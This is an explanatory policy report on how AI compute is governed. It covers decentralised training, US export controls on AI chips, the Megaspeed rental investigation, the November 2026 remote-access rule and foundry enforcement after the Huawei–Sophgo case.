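Training a leading model has usually required thousands of closely connected chips, but developers are now learning to train models on chips that are far apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls a run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across several distant data centres, and "decentralised" if a community contributes the chips and there is no central coordinator.

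A common method gives each site its own copy of the model and a share of the training data. The sites then have to combine what their copies have learned, normally after every step. Epoch AI calculated that training a model like DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. A technique called DiLoCo lets each site take up to 500 steps between exchanges, which would cut this to about ten years. Compressing the exchanged data would reduce the time further.

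These savings make training less efficient. Spreading a run over eight sites instead of one has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power to get the same result.

Decentralised runs are still small, but they are growing quickly. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant 72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that about 20 participants trained over the internet, each using eight Nvidia B200 chips. The training data came to about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. According to Import AI, users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that an early run with a 100-billion-parameter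 model reached about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest centralised ones. Their computing power was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and Epoch AI calculated that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubted that they would catch up this decade, mainly because participants would struggle to bring together enough chips.

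A decentralised run could cross a legal threshold long before then. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, was once faster than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Epoch AI estimated that a network with the same peak speed could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold, in 100 days.

Large companies are developing similar methods, partly because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Spreading out the training doesn't make such companies much harder to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, which would draw an average of more than 800 megawatts each.

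Decentralised training is more of a threat to compute governance, and some of its developers welcome this. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents it as a direct attack on the bottleneck that lets governments use computing power to govern AI. Kryś and colleagues reply that training with less communication does not require less computing power, so export controls remain relevant. A network of a thousand small sites still needs chips but would be much harder to find than one large data centre, which makes control over the sale of new chips more important.

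That control would do little about chips that participants already own. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, supervising smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. A skilled group might be able to hide those transfers. Because cloud providers don't share records, a developer could also split a run among them so that each sees only a small job. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring.

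Ansari describes a broader objection from the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure. But AI does not run equally well on every computer. Sastry and colleagues estimated that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments can regulate them while leaving almost all other computing alone. Mueller's objection would be much stronger if developers could train leading models on linked gaming cards, which Sastry and colleagues consider possible in principle.

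### More computing power at run time

Reasoning models can often solve harder problems if they run for longer. A developer could therefore train a model below a legal limit, then make it more capable by using more computing power each time it runs. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

Whether this helps someone evade controls depends on how much computing power a dangerous use would take. If it needed thousands of chips, it would probably have to run in a large data centre that governments were already monitoring. If it needed only a few, controls on chip sales would be unlikely to stop it.

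In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Running a model for millions of people takes far more chips than running one copy, so a government that restricts chips can limit how widely a company or country uses AI, even after someone has stolen or published the model. It has much less power over a terrorist group that needs only one copy.

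## Export controls on finished AI chips

Since October 2022, anyone selling the most powerful AI chips to China has needed an American licence. BIS restricts chips that exceed its performance limits. Nvidia twice designed new chips that fell just inside the limits, and each time the US government tightened its controls to cover them. The government was slower to act against Chinese companies that rented restricted chips abroad, which was legal until November 2026.

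### How a performance threshold works

BIS scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying the operations per second by the bit length gives similar scores for both. If the scores differ, BIS uses the highest.

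An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion gives the same result. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS ignores those speeds. The main threshold is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP.

If TPP were the only test, a company could get around it by selling the same computing power as several smaller chips. BIS therefore also measures performance density:

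Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 faces the same restrictions as one above 4,800 if its density is 5.92 or more. If Nvidia divided the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 4,000, below the main threshold, but would still need a licence because its density would be 19.4. A second, lower set of limits covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

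A seller can work out both numbers from the chip's specifications, without knowing anything about the buyer. A designer can also use them to calculate exactly how much performance to remove.

### Two rounds of redesign

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Large training runs depend on fast links between chips, so the rule targeted chips suited to them. It did not yet include performance density.

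Nvidia responded by slowing the links. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with a similar cut. Nvidia's specifications give these figures for the chips that mattered most in the years that followed:

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
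| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

The slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later, BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023 and cut off China's access to both the A800 and the H800. It also covered sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, press reports at the time predicted further updates at least once a year.

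Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, 32 points below the lower limit of 2,400. Assuming a die the same size as the H100's, its density was about 2.9, so it also passed the density test. The H20 had 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed, but its memory was faster. A model has to read its parameters from memory each time it produces a piece of text, so memory bandwidth often determines how quickly it answers. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running models, a difference that TPP did not reflect.

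In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 too. The A800 and H800 had stayed on sale for about a year, and the H20 for slightly longer.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

These limits applied to China and some other countries, but a company could still ship large numbers of advanced chips to much of the world. The Biden administration tried to change this in its last days with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025. The rule divided countries into three tiers, according to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The first tier was exempt from licences, the second needed licences that BIS would normally approve, and the third, which included China, could expect refusals. The rule was also meant to limit Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

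Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS then left the rule in its regulations for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. In May 2026, BIS had to explain that Chinese-owned companies in third countries still needed licences, as they had since 2023. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), BIS also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

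During the delay, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). It is hard to say how many of these the Diffusion Rule would have stopped, since BIS would normally have approved sales to second-tier countries. But exporters would have had to apply, which would have given BIS a record of where the chips were going.

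### Licensed sales to China

In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit was new, and high memory bandwidth had made the H20 attractive. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify for case-by-case review, though the MI325X does so narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

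The H200 has almost seven times the processing speed of the H20, and BIS attached several conditions to its sale:

- The seller's total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number it has shipped for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller stated.
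- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely, and the seller must list remote users from China and seven other places.

The condition on foundry capacity makes sense because the market is concentrated. TSMC makes chips for both American and Chinese buyers, so a wafer used for one group may be unavailable to the other. By contrast, the last condition relies heavily on Chinese companies to police access to their own data centres.

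Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At more than $20,000 per chip, that would be fewer than 120,000 chips. The sales were about a twentieth of what Nvidia had earned from its largest cloud customers in the June quarter. Although the January rule did not require it to stop, Nvidia told analysts on 17 November 2026 that it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts.

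### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips smugglers have brought into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that they have brought in more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips. That would power about 1.2 million H100s, based on the power draw of Nvidia's eight-chip server and excluding cooling. That many H100s would have about a quarter of the AI computing power that the main designers sold worldwide in the last three months of 2025. The total would be greater if many of the smuggled chips are newer, more efficient models.

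Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. This gap is less suspicious because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia would appear only in the Chinese figures. The figures also include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

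Nanos and colleagues argue that the servers linked to Malaysia and Indonesia, which cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, are far too expensive to be ordinary servers. The average price rose sharply in 2026. They calculate from public trade figures that this trade was worth at least $11 billion in 2026.

This is good evidence that expensive AI servers reached China through other countries, but it does not show that every shipment was illegal. Nanos and colleagues believe re-export from the United States is the largest source of chips, and licensed H200s also had to pass through the United States for testing. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate relies partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

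As a rough comparison, Epoch AI estimates that China had about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By the end of 2025 this would have been somewhat more than 1.6 million H100-equivalents, including Huawei's chips and those Nvidia had sold legally. The two estimates are easiest to reconcile if many of the smuggled chips arrived in 2026, when the average server price jumped.

### Remote rental and the Megaspeed investigation

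Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company could rent them from a data centre in another country, because BIS did not consider such rentals exports. BIS had taken this view in 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, and had not changed it.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner, built its business on renting out computing power. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that the company used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold their computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

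American investigators suspect that some advanced chips may have been physically diverted to China. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports, citing the Justice and Commerce departments, that Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Its public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials, and Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

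The handling of the Megaspeed case has become a political dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist but that Commerce, which was in charge, did not. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry, and both questions remain unresolved.

### The November 2026 rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and effective from 19 November, requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The bureau sees an unacceptable risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. Microsoft could therefore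 still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

The licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies applies anywhere outside the United States once a data centre provides those companies with a total TPP above 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. BIS reviews applications case by case. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum 16-bit speed for 100 days, 760 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power for small projects without a licence, but not enough to train a leading model.

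To make it harder to split work between sites, BIS treats data centres as one if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count them as one. A Chinese company might still be able to rent from several unconnected operators, each below the limit, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked sites rather than everything one customer rents.

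Data-centre owners who bought chips for permitted customers need a licence before using them to serve Chinese companies above the limit, even if someone else exported the chips. Owners who were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those who miss the deadline may face restrictions on future purchases. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, is exempt.

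The same document formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and gave foundries fewer ways to show that a customer's chip does not need a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

The Commerce Department appears to have issued the rule on remote access reluctantly. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted to the end. Trade policy had delayed other controls too. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change for a year because of trade talks with China.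 In both cases, the government had the legal authority to act but was divided about using it.

Sellers reacted quickly to the November rule, and some went further than it required. CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia chips had told "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI chips, that they would not supply them if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Nvidia's earlier policy was to refuse customers that rented more than half their GPUs to such companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Nvidia also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Owners put thousands of B300s, a more powerful version of the B200, up for sale, and rental prices for the chip fell by about 7 per cent in a month. China has threatened countermeasures.

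On 20 November, President Trump went further, saying that the United States was not allowing data centres to go to other countries and would impose "tremendous penalties". He gave no details and said he had not briefed his own officials.

### What one dominant seller contributed

Having one dominant seller made the thresholds easier to manage. BIS could see which Nvidia chips Chinese customers were buying and adjust the limits accordingly, and the January 2026 rule names the H200. The TPP formula would also work with fifty sellers, but BIS would have more new designs to check, and more companies would be looking for gaps in the formula.

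Nvidia's size also helped it adapt. A company that expects billions of dollars in Chinese sales can afford to make a special, slower chip for that market, while a startup with the same legal options might give up on China. These chips left China with less computing power than it would have had under free trade, but far more than under a complete ban on Nvidia's sales.

A dominant seller's caution has a large effect. When Nvidia halted licensed sales to China, the country lost its main legal source of advanced American chips without any new ban. In a market with many sellers, another company with a suitable chip might have applied for licences and taken the orders. AMD could still do so, but it sells far fewer chips. A government can't rely on such restraint, because the seller can reverse its decision whenever its commercial interests or its view of the political risk changes.

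Market concentration helps enforcement much less after the first sale. In the Megaspeed case, investigators could get sales records from Nvidia alone, and Nvidia could refuse further orders. But it did so only about a year after the investigation began, and its refusal did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had. To trace those, officials needed to inspect data centres or obtain records from their operators. They would have needed to do the same if Nvidia had been one of fifty chip designers, although they would also have had to collect sales records from the others.

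Rental is even harder to observe, because the same chip can serve a permitted customer and then a restricted one without moving. Verifying a chip's location would not show who was using it. The November rule therefore relies on data-centre operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers. The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States, where Chinese companies may legally build data centres and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

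BIS has requested a $215 million budget increase for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team, according to Miller & Chevalier. The team will need to watch a growing second-hand market. Owners now selling their B300s can find buyers without going through Nvidia. The new rule can require a licence for such a sale, but BIS may not learn of the sale unless one of the parties applies for one.

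## Enforcing export controls at the foundry: the Huawei–Sophgo case

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can design its own, but it still needs a foundry to make them. Since TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, its foundries should be one of the easiest places to enforce American controls. Yet TSMC made perhaps almost 3 million AI dies for the Chinese company Sophgo, and the same die was found in a processor from Huawei, which TSMC was not allowed to supply.

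### From Sophgo's orders to the Entity List

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. A year later it extended the foreign direct product rule so that foundries using American tools needed a licence to make Huawei's chips. TSMC had made Huawei's first Ascend 910 AI processors, but says it has not supplied the company since mid-September 2020.

Sophgo was a chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a Chinese maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. It was not on the list, and it placed orders with TSMC in its own name.

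In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, opened one of Huawei's newer processors, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing the result, and TSMC notified the Commerce Department. Later that month Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo because a chip it made for Sophgo matched the one in the Huawei processor.

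The Commerce Department then ordered TSMC by letter to stop, from 11 November, supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company this way without first publishing a rule. The order also covered Chinese designers with no known connection to Huawei.

BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for foundries released at the same time, mentions 16 related listings, 14 under China and two under Singapore.

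Both Chinese companies denied wrongdoing. Sophgo said it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, and that it had sent TSMC a report to prove this. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect. A stockpile from before the rule could explain a TSMC die in a Huawei product, but not why the die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo. The match is strong evidence that Sophgo's dies reached Huawei, but it does not show who passed them on or whether anyone at TSMC suspected it.

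### The estimate of 3 million dies

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the American think tank RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. His figure is an estimate of TSMC's production of these dies, and Reuters did not publish the calculation behind it. Nobody has counted the dies in Huawei's products. A month earlier, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had reported a lower figure from government officials, who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them.

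The higher estimate is plausible given the money involved. Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, based on a legal limit of twice the value of the transactions. That implies sales of at least $500 million, or about $170 for each of 3 million dies. If a 7-nanometre wafer cost around $10,000 and yielded 60 usable dies of this size, each die would cost $167. This is only a rough check, since the wafer price and yield are assumptions and the two estimates may be based on some of the same information.

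TSMC could easily have overlooked $500 million in sales, since its 2024 revenue was about $90 billion. The dies were far more important to Huawei. Its Ascend 910C processor combines two of them, so 3 million dies would be enough for up to 1.5 million processors.

### What a foundry can see

A foundry always knows which manufacturing process it is using and how large each die is, so it can estimate the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip.

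A foundry may not know how fast the finished chip will be. BIS found that some contracts prevent foundries from analysing confidential material such as a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance can be hard to work out even with the file. A foundry therefore often had to take the customer's word for the performance figure that determined whether the chip needed a licence.

If another company packages the chip, the foundry also can't be sure what will go into the package. Modern processors often combine several dies, and the customer may add HBM after the dies leave the foundry. A die that looks too weak to need a licence can become part of a much more powerful product.

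The customer's true identity is the hardest thing to establish. Sophgo was a real company with its own products, which made it a more convincing customer than a newly created firm. BIS says it has seen persistent attempts to evade its rules through intermediaries and shell companies. A design house can add another intermediary between the foundry and the real customer.

TSMC has not published an account of how it checked Sophgo. In its annual report for 2024, it warned investors that its position in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final use and users of its chips. But Heim told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this chip for any company based in China, because the design showed that it was for AI and there was a risk that it would reach a company like Huawei.

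TSMC might have had no way to discover Huawei's involvement, but it knew that a Chinese company was ordering a large, advanced die. If the finished chip exceeded the American performance limits, it needed an export licence even if Sophgo kept every unit.

### The old warning sign

In October 2023 BIS had given foundries a way to spot suspicious orders without relying on the customer's own figures. If a product would contain both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the foundry had to treat it as a "red flag", a sign that the chip probably needed a licence. It then had to ask what the chip was for, who would use it and where it would end up. If the answers didn't settle whether a licence was needed, the foundry was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for one.

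BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its performance limits. For example, the H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of nearly 200 per billion transistors. At the same ratio, a chip with 49 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 9,700, twice the main limit of 4,800, without triggering the warning.

A customer could avoid the warning even more easily by using an outside packaging company. BIS gives the example of a customer that orders a die with a transistor count just below the limit, then hires another company to build it into a product that exceeds the performance limits. If the die had 49 billion transistors, for instance, the foundry would see only a single die below the limit, without HBM, and ship it. The packaging company could then put two of these dies in one package and add HBM. The finished processor would have 98 billion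 transistors, more than an H100, and at the H100's TPP per transistor, its TPP would be about 19,400.

In this example, the customer only has to mislead the foundry about what happens to the die next. The foundry's measurements of the die are correct, so nobody has to forge a document about it.

### The presumption and three ways to overcome it

The January 2025 rule reversed the default by presuming that advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips. The presumption covers any processor that a foundry makes with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. Foundries had to comply from 31 January 2025.

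A 16-nanometre process is much older than those used for leading AI chips, so the presumption also covers processors for phones, cars and many other products. BIS chose this test because a foundry can check its own process immediately. BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption, to avoid requiring licences for many harmless chips.

The first depends on the designer. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, which included Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom and the startup Cerebras. A foundry can accept an approved designer's figures for a chip's performance. Other designers could count as "authorised" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries and agreed to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Neither they nor their ultimate parent could be in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

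The foundry can also overcome the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and confirming that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry then doesn't have to trust the customer about what will be in the package.

The third way is for an approved packaging company to confirm the same thing. BIS initially approved 24 companies, including TSMC, Samsung, ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

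Until the end of 2026, the limit is 30 billion transistors, with or without HBM. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no separate figure for 2028.

To count transistors, the foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into each square millimetre. If a process can fit 100 million, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as having 30 billion, even if the designer used some of the space less densely. The foundry therefore doesn't need the design file. It then adds up the counts for all the dies in a package.

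Adding up the transistors across dies deals with BIS's example, because two dies of 49 billion transistors each count as 98 billion. Dividing them into four smaller dies would not change the total. If the customer wants a packaging company that BIS has not approved, nobody can give the required confirmation, so the foundry has to treat the dies as restricted chips.

A chip below the limit could still be powerful. At the H100's efficiency, about 24 billion transistors would be enough for a TPP of 4,800. BIS considers it very unlikely that a package below the limit would be an advanced AI chip, but a very efficient design could be one. The limit applies to each package separately, so a customer could buy many smaller chips and connect them on circuit boards. Those connections would usually be slower and use more power than those inside a package.

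As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have used the first route, so TSMC or an approved packaging company would have had to vouch for the finished package. A large AI die would probably have failed the transistor test, and TSMC could not have handed bare dies to an unapproved company without a licence. If this rule had been in force earlier, TSMC could probably have stopped the orders without learning that Huawei was involved.

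### Vetting and reporting

For authorised designers, the foundry must complete a vetting form. The form covers whether the designer is a legitimate company, whether any party to the sale appears on American screening lists, and whether the order looks odd, for example because it names a freight company as the final destination or because someone is overpaying. The foundry must investigate any worrying answer before it goes ahead.

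The foundry also sends BIS a report every three months with the designer's name and address, the completed form, and the type and number of products the designer bought. The first reports, covering the three months to 30 April 2025, were due by the end of May.

BIS gave this job to foundries because only a few can make such chips, while they work with many more designers and packaging companies. This concentration makes the system easier to run. If dozens of foundries could make advanced chips, BIS would have to collect and compare reports from all of them.

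However, the reports do not give BIS a full record of AI chip production. A foundry no longer has to file them once BIS has approved the designer, and the approved list includes the companies that design most of the world's AI chips. The rule is meant to catch disguised Huawei orders, so it gathers information about lesser-known designers. A government that wanted to track every AI chip would need to extend the reporting to approved designers such as Nvidia and Google.

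BIS approval is supposed to replace trust in the designer's own account. The review committee considers the company's record on export controls, its relationships with other companies, its ability to prevent misuse of computing power and whether officials should inspect it before approval. Companies from embargoed countries can't apply, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. BIS can suspend or withdraw an approval.

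### The deadline moves to December 2026

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer without approval could keep the status only if it applied for approval, and then only for 180 days from its application date. Six days before the deadline, BIS postponed it until the end of the year. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), BIS explained that companies needed more time to apply and officials needed more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and lead to about 20 more approved designers.

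A company that applies on 31 December 2026 can therefore remain authorised until 29 June 2027. If BIS hasn't decided by then, the foundry will need another way to overcome the presumption, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the designer.

The delay meant that the system depended for longer on foundries to find out who owned authorised designers, which BIS had not vetted individually. This was a weakness because a Chinese company that secretly controlled a designer in Taiwan could benefit if the foundry believed the ownership papers. Quarterly reports gave BIS a chance to notice, though possibly only after the chips had shipped.

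### The November 2026 change

After January 2025, Chinese designers could still have advanced chips made if the package was small enough. In June 2026, two US senators, one from each party, asked for tighter rules on chips that foundries make for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the Taipei Times article *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

Under the rule that took effect on 19 November, a foundry can no longer overcome the presumption by packaging the chip itself or using an approved packaging company if the designer or its ultimate parent is in certain countries. This leaves only the route for approved or authorised designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) lists the affected countries as those that already faced restrictions, including China and Russia, plus Malaysia and the four other countries for which the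 same rule introduced licences.

The effect differs by country:

| Who vouches for the chip | Chinese designer, January 2025 | Chinese designer, since 19 November 2026 | Malaysian designer without a Chinese parent, since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer, with BIS approval | No | No | Yes, if BIS approves it |
| The foundry, after packaging the chip | Yes, below the transistor limit | No | No |
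| An approved packaging company | Yes, below the transistor limit | No | No |

The new rule, as 이 explains, is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI processor into pieces below the transistor limit and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. A foundry can measure each piece accurately and still miss this plan. The rule relies less on measurements of the chip and more on who designed it.

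This makes the rule harder to evade through engineering, but it affects many more ordinary chips. A Malaysian startup that wants a small 12-nanometre processor may now need a licence to receive it unless BIS has approved the startup as a designer. Small designers without approved status had been the main users of the other two routes, and the Korean foundries and packaging companies that served them could lose business.

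TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips don't need HBM or advanced packaging. Before the halt, some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a source told Reuters. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, but TSMC had been allowed to check certain Chinese designs itself and decide that they fell outside the controls.

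TSMC's new guidance also covers customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The checks extend to orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. The Straits Times, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Samsung, the other large foundry outside China that could take such orders, had also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. A customer rejected by TSMC would therefore have had trouble moving its order to Korea.

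### Penalties on suppliers

Under US law, the maximum civil fine for each export control violation is the greater of a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars and twice the value of the transaction. For large sales of chips or equipment, the maximum is therefore twice the transaction's value.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that an investigation into the Sophgo dies could lead to a $1 billion penalty for TSMC. As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor TSMC had announced a penalty, although some websites have treated it as settled. TSMC has said that it obeys the law and is cooperating with the Commerce Department.

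Other suppliers have paid penalties for breaching export controls. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over unlicensed shipments through its South Korean subsidiary to the Chinese foundry SMIC. Because the law caps fines at twice the value of the transactions, the equipment must have been worth at least about $126 million. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of drives in breach of the foreign direct product rule. The same cap would have allowed a fine of about $2.2 billion.

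The difference between these cases affects how carefully a foundry will vet its customers. Suppose a foundry sells dies worth $500 million and half of that is profit. If it expects the maximum fine of $1 billion when caught, the sale loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds one in four. If it expects to pay the same proportion of sales as Seagate, about 27 per cent, the fine would be roughly $136 million, and the sale would be profitable even if the foundry were certain to be caught. This calculation ignores the damage to the foundry's reputation and its relations with Washington, which may matter more to TSMC than the fine.

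The United States could also punish a company by cutting it off from American goods and technology. It can hardly do that to TSMC, because American companies depend on TSMC for nearly all their AI chips. The threat would be more credible against a smaller foundry with ten competitors.

### One foundry, one point of failure

TSMC's dominance made it much easier to respond to the breach. Once TechInsights identified the die, TSMC could compare it with its orders and find the customer. One letter from the Commerce Department then stopped TSMC from making certain AI chips for any customer in China. BIS could base its later rule on measurements that a few foundries already take, instead of trying to supervise every designer and packaging company.

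But TSMC's size also meant that one mistake could give Huawei a large supply of dies. Sophgo had to pass only TSMC's checks, and TSMC had the world's best manufacturing processes and enough spare capacity to fill the order. American officials could not recall the dies once they reached China.

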